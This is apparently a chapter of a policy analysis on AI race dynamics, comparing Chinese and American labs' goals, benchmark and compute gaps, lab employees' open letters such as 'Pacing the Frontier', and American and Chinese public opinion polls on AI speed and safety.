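### What Chinese companies want

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and funded it from his hedge fund, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. He said its problem was the American ban on advanced chips, never money. He also said China could not remain a follower forever, which suggests some national pride.

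Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective. He argued that AGI could transform or replace work that makes up about half of the world's output. Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, less than a quarter of what Amazon expects to spend in 2026 alone. That September, Wu called AGI only a starting point and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

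Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has also described AGI as his company's aim. So have the leaders of Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Anthropic took in more than that every day in the third quarter of 2026. Yet by July 2026, Z.ai's shares were worth $65 billion, over 600 times its 2025 revenue, so its investors expect very fast growth.

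People in China mean different things by AGI. Several prominent scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, think that true AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. Some of the people building frontier models in China also doubt that they can overtake the American leaders. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company doing so within three to five years at 20% or less. He pointed out that American labs had far more computing power and could devote much of it to research, while Chinese labs needed most of theirs to serve customers.

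Chinese labs also compete with one another, and this commercial race would continue even without American labs. In May 2024, DeepSeek began charging 1 yuan, about 14 cents, per million input tokens for its V2 model. Within weeks, ByteDance and Alibaba had cut their prices steeply, Alibaba by up to 97%, and Baidu had made two models free. Before the Lunar New Year in 2026, Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan for promotions to attract people to its Qwen app, and Tencent set aside 1 billion for its rival chatbot.

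Competition also helps explain why so many Chinese labs publish open-weight models. According to Graylin, Alibaba wants to bring customers to its cloud business, DeepSeek wants to attract researchers, and MiniMax, which earns about 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, wants developers to build on them. Publishing also lets a lab with few chips reach people it could not serve itself. Liang gave another reason in his 2024 interview, saying that giving technology away was an honour and made a company culturally attractive. This is an unusually direct statement of a prestige motive, though he also thought publishing the models helped recruitment.

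Graylin argues that these companies' choices are not a national strategy, and that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. The Chinese state can still direct the labs. It has pressed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release, and it requires companies to get approval before they buy Nvidia's H200, which can delay even a lab whose founder wants AGI as soon as possible.

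### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. Its method, taken from school exams, uses many results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. The scores use the same scale as Chatbot Arena's, so an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed only about 7% of the time.

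From these scores, CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results, from different tests, put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, just behind GPT-5.5's 100%. But it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on a set of abstract puzzles that outsiders have mostly not seen, and 44% to 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

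The gap is larger on the less public tests, probably for two reasons. Public questions, or very similar ones, may have been in a model's training data. Many of the public tests have also become so easy that good and excellent models get nearly the same score. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and might welcome evidence that they work. However, CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results.

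Newer Chinese models have done somewhat better. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar to GPT-5.2, a model six months older. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. But Opus 4.6 did significantly better on the private software test, even though Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 above the newer Opus 4.7 at coding.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some key benchmarks, according to DW. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI found a larger gap in hacking skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. K3 also did not take control of the target program in any of 41 tasks. The best models did so in about 20.

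Other observers compare scores instead of dates. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap between Chinese and US models fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. Yet in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation.

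| Source of estimate | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, July 2026 | Leading Chinese models | 6% in performance |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Leading Chinese models | About 3% in performance |

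A 3% gap and an eight-month gap can both be right, because an average depends heavily on which tests go into it. V4 Pro was 3% behind GPT-5.5 on the mathematics problems and over 40% behind on the abstract puzzles. For judging race pressure, months are the more useful measure because they indicate how long an American lab could wait before a Chinese one caught up. CAISI's results are also the best documented. But all these figures compare released models. The leading American labs use stronger models internally, so the gap in what researchers can use may be wider.

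### The gap in computing power

American labs have a much larger advantage in hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (2026) found that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus II in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

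Estimates of national totals also show a wide gap, which matters because comparing single sites could mislead if China had spread its chips over many smaller ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's and says the advantage is growing.

There are two possible explanations for how China is only months behind with a tenth of the computing power. One is that following takes less computing power than leading, because a lab that knows an approach works can skip most of the failed experiments and can train on a leading model's outputs. If this is the main reason, Chinese labs could stay close for years and still be unable to overtake, because those shortcuts would disappear once they were in front. The other is that Chinese researchers have found more efficient methods, as DeepSeek has done several times.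 In that case, they might overtake if they got more chips.

### Weeks from a domestic rival, months from China

Launch dates suggest that the gap between American labs is usually weeks, though no government body publishes a similar estimate for them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 a month after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1.

Suppose a lab wants three extra months to test a new model. A domestic rival one month behind would overtake it and stay ahead for two months. A Chinese lab eight months behind would still be five months behind when the tests ended, so the lab could delay without losing its lead if China were the only competition. A lab that says it cannot wait three months must be worried mostly about other American labs, or must think that Chinese labs are much closer than CAISI does.

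This reasoning applies to a lab that slows down alone. If the American labs all slowed together, none would lose ground to the others, and their lead over China would limit how long they could slow down without falling behind. A shared delay of a year would erase an eight-month lead unless Chinese labs slowed too. An agreement among American labs could therefore make China matter more to their decisions than it does now.

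It also assumes that a lab minds losing to either rival about equally. Suppose the three-month delay gives an American competitor a 60% chance of taking the lead and a Chinese one a 5% chance. If the lab's leaders thought a Chinese lead would be 12 times as bad, the two risks would weigh the same. If they thought it 50 times as bad, as someone who fears permanent Chinese dominance might, China would be the main reason to hurry even though it was further behind. Armstrong and colleagues left this unequal enmity out of their model.

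A lead of months can also vanish suddenly. According to a May 2026 Lawfare article, AI knowledge is "leaky" because others rapidly copy and distil it. If spies stole an American lab's newest model, China would have it the same day, though it would still lack the chips to run as many copies. This risk is a reason to invest in security rather than speed.

Chinese developers can put pressure on American prices without reaching the frontier. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that CAISI considered most comparable, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

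### Is the race between states two-sided?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race between the United States and China for global dominance through AI began as a fiction and largely remains one. His reasoning, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length, is that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but almost everyone who describes AI this way is in the West. Many of them would gain investment or looser regulation if others believed them. He writes that the actual race to AGI is between "predominantly US-headquartered companies". He accepts that AI might one day give the leader a lasting advantage over everyone else, but denies that China has been acting as if this were about to happen.

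Several facts about China's conduct support him. Transformer reports that China's government has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, though any serious state programme to build AGI would need to. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through whole economies and did not make one country permanently dominant. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. These sources are not fully independent, because the Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite both of his papers.

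Chinese labs' open-weight releases also fit his argument. A government that expected the country with the best AI to rule the world would not let its companies give their best models to everyone, including the Pentagon. The releases are limited evidence, though, because a lab that is behind gives away little that the leaders don't already have, and Alibaba is already debating whether to publish less to protect its revenue. If Chinese labs took the lead and still published everything, that would be much stronger evidence.

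The opposing case rests more on what China is building and buying. In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of financing for AI and related industries over five years. That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should mobilise the whole nation to become self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips. The party's proposals for the new five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in semiconductors and other key technologies. Chinese authorities have reportedly warned AI leaders not to travel to the United States, partly in case they reveal confidential information. These warnings look like the start of the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues did not find.

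This case is stronger because Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier despite four years of export controls, and because the head of one of China's largest technology companies says he is aiming for superintelligence. On this view, the lack of a declared state race for AGI is only weak evidence that China is not racing. The American government has no AGI programme either, yet people still consider the United States to be in the race. Beijing might also avoid announcing such a goal if doing so would bring tighter export controls.

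Beijing's policy on foreign chips is the best test between these views, because the government had to choose between faster AI progress now and independence later. After the United States cleared H200 sales, Chinese labs could have bought far better chips than before. Yet Graylin cites remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that Chinese companies had bought none by about spring 2026, and Graylin attributes this partly to China's own approval rules. A government that expected AGI within a year or two, and thought the winner would dominate, would have let its labs buy as many as they could. China accepted slower progress to build up its own chip industry, which makes sense if it expects the competition to last for decades.

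On this evidence, China and the United States are knowingly competing for technological and military strength, which is the weak form of the geopolitical motive. There is much less evidence that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence, and even if it wanted to, it would not have the chips to set the pace for American labs any time soon. Some Chinese companies share the American labs' goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh is therefore right to describe the AGI race as mainly American in terms of who leads and who spends the most, but understates how many Chinese founders would like to win.

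American actions could also change China's position. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and Rendall and colleagues warn that such talk could provoke the race it describes. Transformer reports a small example from July 2025, when Chinese and foreign experts were meeting in Shanghai as the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

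## What do AI researchers and lab employees say?

Lab employees who publicly explain why AI is moving so fast blame competition between companies, or competition in general, more often than rivalry with China. University researchers rarely name either as their main worry. None of the main surveys of researchers or lab staff asks them to rank geopolitical, commercial and prestige motives, so the evidence comes from answers to other questions.

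### What researchers worry about

The largest recent survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), comes from University College London. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses, or 4.3% of those invited. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and all of them answered before DeepSeek released R1 and the White House published its AI Action Plan.

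One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 written answers into topics, assigning up to three topics to each answer.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use (the most common answer) | 10.6% |
| Control of AI by a few dominant actors | 3.9% |
| Development for profit instead of the public interest | 3.2% |
| Conduct of big technology companies | 2.1% |
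| Speed of development | 1.6% |
| International competition or conflict | 0.2% |

About 120 people named profit and about seven named geopolitics. These counts do not show what respondents think drives the labs, because someone can believe that governments are racing and still worry more about fraud. The survey also gave respondents an extra chance to criticise companies by asking whether the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. A majority agreed that it does, but O'Donovan and colleagues report no matching question about governments.

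About half of respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and those who did were much more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This fits the "better us than them" argument, but the survey cannot show whether this belief makes people want faster development or whether AI enthusiasts tend to hold both views.

Older surveys provide even less evidence about motives. The best-known one collected mainly forecasts from 2,778 researchers in 2023, including their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. In a smaller survey of 475 members of an AI association, 77% prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI.

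### What risk experts say about competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. The study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and the 68 who rated competitive dynamics gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. This put it level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of a list of 24 risks.

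The experts also estimated the chance that, within five years, each risk would cause a catastrophe, meaning over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society. They gave one estimate for current practice and another assuming governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Current practice | With precautions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
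| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |

The experts seem to have thought that precautions would reduce the risk from competition more than the other two risks. But the researchers deliberately left the precautions vague, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few more safety tests.

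The whole panel was less worried about competition than the specialists were. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often. This difference may arise because people often give high ratings to the dangers they study. Only nine panellists said they worked at a frontier AI company, so the study provides little evidence about opinion inside the labs.

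The researchers' definition of competitive dynamics covers both companies and states, but some experts distinguished between the two in their written comments. One expected "competitive pressures and market forces" to push firms into releasing models they knew to be harmful. Another thought that developers could easily make the race less intense, for example by jointly owning an insurance company and policing one another through it, but was "less certain about the situation at the international level".

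### Interviews with people from the labs

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) come closer to asking lab staff about racing. They invited 182 people to interviews in August and September 2025, and 25 accepted, including seven researchers at frontier labs and four who had left one. The interviewees were asked whether a lab whose AI could do AI research would sell that AI or keep it for itself.

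Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such a model internal, four expected a public release, and six said it would depend. In 12 of the 25 interviews, people said a lab would keep the model internal to protect its competitive advantage, and in ten interviews they said financial pressure would force a release. A start-up founder said that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue.

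These answers describe competing pressures on labs to keep their best model hidden so they stay ahead, and to sell it because they need money. Both pressures come mainly from other companies and investors, and both could still make a lab develop the model quickly.

Fear of misuse or copying came up in six interviews as a reason for secrecy. Some interviewees expected new models to become known because of a culture of boasting about capabilities, which is the only hint of a prestige motive in the interviews. A professor from China said that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". That contradicts what the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot say about their own aims, though it may be true of many smaller companies.

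The counts are rough. One researcher sorted the interviewees' reasons into categories without anyone checking the work, and ten interviewees were found through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviewers also raised the subject of automated AI research themselves, so the answers are about how interviewees expect labs to behave once AI research is automated rather than why labs are hurrying now.

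Current and former Google DeepMind staff told Fortune (2026) that the lab had become more tightly organised around improving and selling its Gemini models as Google tried to catch OpenAI and Anthropic. Some thought this was displacing the open-ended science that had attracted them. People who leave may exaggerate their complaints, and rivals were also offering them a lot of money. Still, their account fits the commercial motive and suggests that Google is willing to disappoint scientists who came for the research.

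### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several rival labs published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

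The statement says that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. People could therefore sign it whether they thought the main problem was China or OpenAI.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The employees were not acting independently of their managers. Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

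GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list of signatories on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The copy had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The table divides the number of signatories from each company by the company's LinkedIn staff count, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff who signed |
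|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 10,219 at Google DeepMind | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No separate figure for AI staff | Unknown |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Unknown | Unknown |

Google's share is probably too high, because some of its signatories work outside DeepMind. LinkedIn counts are also inexact, since they depend on people keeping their profiles up to date.

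Anthropic employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI employees and five times as likely as Google employees, but they were not necessarily that much more likely to agree with the statement. The table would look the same if half the staff at each lab agreed, and 19% of those people signed at Anthropic, 6% at OpenAI and 4% at Google. Anthropic's staff may have found it easier to sign because their chief executive had signed, or more of them may have heard about the statement before it came out.

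More than a thousand insiders, including some of the most senior, signed the statement in support of preparing to slow down, but the list of signatories cannot show what most employees think. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers, or never seen the statement. Mowshowitz noticed that nobody prominent from xAI had signed.

The list grew slowly after the first day. It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it a day later, 1,273 on 30 July according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August according to Willison. About 86% of the 1,324 had signed by the end of the first day, so the organisers had probably reached most people willing to sign before the press did.

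### What the signatories blame

Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories added a public comment. The table sorts these comments by the source of pressure the signatory names. A comment counts only if the signatory blames a race, competition, incentives or some other outside pressure for the speed of AI development or for neglect of safety. Comments that only call for caution or cooperation do not count.

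| Source of pressure | Comments | Commenters' employers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies or markets only | 7 | Anthropic 3, Google 3, OpenAI 1 |
| Countries only, or mainly | 3 | OpenAI 3 |
| Both companies and countries | 4 | OpenAI 3, Meta 1 |
| A race or pressure with no named source | 8 | Google 3, OpenAI 2, Meta 2, Anthropic 1 |
| None | 48 | Anthropic 18, Google 10, Meta 11, OpenAI 6, others 3 |

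Among the comments that name a source, 11 mention companies or markets and seven mention countries. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that competition forces all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Grace Atwood of Anthropic blamed "commercial pressures in the AI race", and Toby Scales of Google Cloud warned against letting "the demands of capital markets" shape AI. The other comments about companies or markets do not mention money, so they are evidence of rivalry between companies but not necessarily of a commercial motive.

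Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, made the clearest case for the geopolitical explanation. He thought that American labs could coordinate fairly easily, and that an arms race with China was a much larger threat. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advanced.

Six of the 15 commenters from OpenAI named rivalry between countries as a source of pressure, but none of the 22 from Anthropic did, although Anthropic warns about China more than most American labs do. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split, but the commenters chose to write and may have read one another's remarks. Some may also have seen no need to repeat what the statement already said about countries.

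At least 18 comments contain calls for international cooperation, more than twice as many as mention international rivalry. Most of these commenters may be repeating the statement's request. They may also think that a slowdown in one country would not last, even if companies are the ones rushing now.

Nobody blamed the race on a wish to be first or famous. The closest anyone came was a Meta project manager's remark that people should take responsibility "beyond ego". But employees might overlook a prestige motive in themselves, and they would have had little reason to accuse their colleagues of vanity in a joint appeal.

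These counts depend on judgement. For example, Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that competitive dynamics and antitrust rules make coordination harder. Her comment is in the fourth group because she did not say who was competing, but another reader might put it in the first because antitrust law applies to companies. Moving a few comments like hers would not change the main result, that most signatories did not say where the pressure comes from.

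The commenters also disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "insane and suicidal". Neither risked much by signing, because the request was only for preparation and their employer supported it.

Resigning is a greater personal sacrifice than signing. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed in July, announced in September that he was leaving. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he urged other AI researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions". That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI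 race* (2026). Pachocki stayed at OpenAI, which is consistent with his statement if he thinks one person's departure would not slow the race, but staying is also more comfortable than resigning.

### Employees and national-security work

Some lab employees have tried to limit their companies' work for the American military. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they asked their leaders not to let the military use the companies' AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

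Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures supporting such limits on 27 February, and Fortune (2026) later reported nearly 900. Employees of rival companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's public statements about OpenAI's Pentagon deal "straight up lies". Staff at the two companies evidently cooperated despite their chief executives' rivalry.

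The letter describes race pressure from a customer rather than a foreign rival. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the employees accused officials of dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in". They argued that this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood, so they stated their positions publicly. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the July statement, which he hoped would establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In February, public solidarity did not stop OpenAI from signing its contract for classified work.

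The two lists of signatures show how much an employer's position may matter. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* breaks down the February letter's signatures by company on 28 February.

| Employer | Pentagon letter, 28 February | "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 573 | 191 |
| OpenAI | 93 | 330 |

OpenAI's managers were negotiating with the Pentagon in February but endorsed the pacing statement in July. More than three times as many of their employees signed the pacing statement as signed the Pentagon letter. The endorsement may explain only part of the increase, because the company had also been hiring and the two documents covered different subjects. At Google, far more people signed the Pentagon letter than the pacing statement, perhaps because the letter's signatories came from throughout the company.

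In April, more than 560 Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They argued that harmful uses could occur on secret networks without their knowledge. The signatories included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers.

Refusing all classified work is hard to reconcile with wanting the strongest possible American military. The February letter fits a geopolitical motive more easily, since someone can want the United States to stay ahead of China and still oppose the surveillance of Americans, as Amodei does. Employees who favoured military work had no comparable letter to sign, so the signatures do not show how many of them there were. The academics in the London survey were also cool towards military AI, showing much less enthusiasm for government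 funding of it than for funding AI in healthcare and education.

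## Do the American and Chinese publics want a race?

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but most also think AI is developing too fast. When pollsters ask them to choose between speed and safety, they usually choose safety. Chinese respondents are far more optimistic about AI, though pollsters have published little on whether they want China to lead or to develop AI faster.

People cite polls to support three claims: that the public wants its country to be ahead, that it wants faster development, and that it would accept a slowdown if the rival slowed too. Each claim needs separate evidence. For example, a voter who wants America ahead might prefer holding China back with export controls to speeding up American labs.

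### Wanting to lead

In June 2026, 43% of American adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), while 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%), as were people aged 65 and over compared with those under 30 (56% to 26%).

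*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, seems to describe a more competitive public. RAND asked 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. It reported that 72% gave at least a 6, including 37% who gave a 10, and concluded that the public agreed with the White House that AI was a must-win contest.

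The two surveys' results are closer than they appear. Pew's 43% leaves out the 34% who called leadership "somewhat important". Including them brings the total to 77%, near RAND's 72%. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. About three-quarters of Americans therefore want the United States to lead, but many of them don't feel strongly about it. None of these questions mentioned the possible downsides of leading.

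RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, even after it controlled for sex, education and age, but they were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that many people want the benefits of a promising technology, and that worry about a Chinese lead comes from their general view of China. This evidence is indirect because RAND did not report asking people to explain their ratings.

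Many Americans also think their country is behind. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. The London consultancy Public First found nearly the opposite in a poll published the same month. Futurism reports that 51% of its American respondents thought the United States was leading, 24% thought China was and 25% didn't know.

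Public First's three figures add up to 100%, so it probably did not offer "about equal" as an answer. The missing option cannot explain the whole difference between the polls, because even if everyone who told Pew the countries were equal had chosen the United States, the share choosing it would have been only 30%. The samples or the exact questions must also have mattered. Neither result is a good guide to who is ahead, since US government tests found that the best Chinese models were months behind. But a belief that China is winning could make voters more receptive to politicians who say there is no time for regulation.

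### Wanting to go faster

Very few Americans want AI to develop faster. In a late September 2026 poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll came from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago.

Pew found almost the same majority in February using a different set of answer options. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said "too quickly", 2% "too slowly", 19% "about the right pace" and 16% "not sure". AP-NORC's three answers, including 27% for "about right", account for almost all of its respondents, so some of those who said the pace was right or too slow may have had no firm opinion.

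Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart during 2026. In a YouGov (2026) poll in early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. By then President Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed his lead. The pollsters' different methods could also explain the change.

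People who think AI is moving too fast may not be thinking about frontier labs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers. Slightly under half wanted the same for competing with China. A truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks might want slower adoption and have no view on how quickly OpenAI trains its next model.

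### When the question names a price

Three pollsters asked Americans to choose between caution and speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research poll of 2,702. The third poll is the Gallup survey.

| Poll | What the question said about the cost of caution | Chose caution | Chose speed |
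|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | AI would develop more slowly | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | The other option was rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China" | About 80% | About 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | China might take the lead | A majority | A minority |

Gallup asked the same people both questions. Since 79% wanted the United States to have more advanced AI and 80% would keep safety rules even if development slowed, at least 59% must have held both views. Gallup's partner in the survey, a group that promotes American technological competitiveness, had little reason to favour a cautious answer.

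Fox News' wording made caution easier to choose, because most people like the sound of a "careful approach" and the question left out the risk that being careful would put China ahead. Change Research's question was a harder test because it included the possibility of China getting ahead. These polls do not show what voters would choose if they were sure that stricter rules would give China the lead.

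Mentioning China seems to change some answers. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found in 2024 that the threat of a Chinese lead in AI could soften support for restrictions. A plurality of respondents thought such a lead was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home, but only a minority favoured rapid development.

The alternatives a poll offers affect its results as much as the arguments it presents. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters whether to ban a local data centre. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57% chose the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards. Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was highest when the alternative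 to mandatory standards was a policy that placed all responsibility on users, which few people would find attractive.

Voters who want both American leadership and caution can also support slowing China down. In a March 2025 Change Research poll, a majority wanted both to keep the American lead in AI and to slow Chinese development. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware.

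### Chinese optimism and its limits

Ipsos (2026), a polling company, asked about 1,000 people in each country the same questions in March and April 2026.

| Answer | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% |
| AI products make me excited | 83% | 33% |
| AI products make me nervous | 40% | 64% |
| AI will improve my country's economy within 3–5 years | 77% | 24% |
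| AI will improve the job market within 3–5 years | 55% | 18% |
| AI is likely to replace my current job within 5 years (workers only) | 52% | 25% |

The gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but the samples differ. Ipsos considers its American sample representative of adults under 75, while its Chinese sample is more urban, educated or affluent than the country as a whole. Weighting by age or sex cannot fully correct for this, because an online panel still misses people who rarely use the internet. Pew and AP-NORC avoid much of the problem by recruiting their panels from random samples of the population.

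The Chinese adults Ipsos did not reach would have to be numerous and very hostile to AI to close the gap. Even if none of them thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, the Chinese figure would still exceed the American 38% as long as the group Ipsos did reach made up more than about 45% of Chinese adults. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a separate survey of employees in 47 countries that also found differences between countries after controlling for age and education.

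Some Chinese respondents may tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them. In the Ipsos survey, 79% agreed with "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway", and 52% agreed with "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work". So at least 31% agreed with both, though the two statements are hard to reconcile. This tendency can't explain all the optimism, because Chinese respondents were less likely than Americans to agree that AI made them nervous. They were also more hopeful about the economy, on a question where respondents chose between "better", "worse" and "the same" instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

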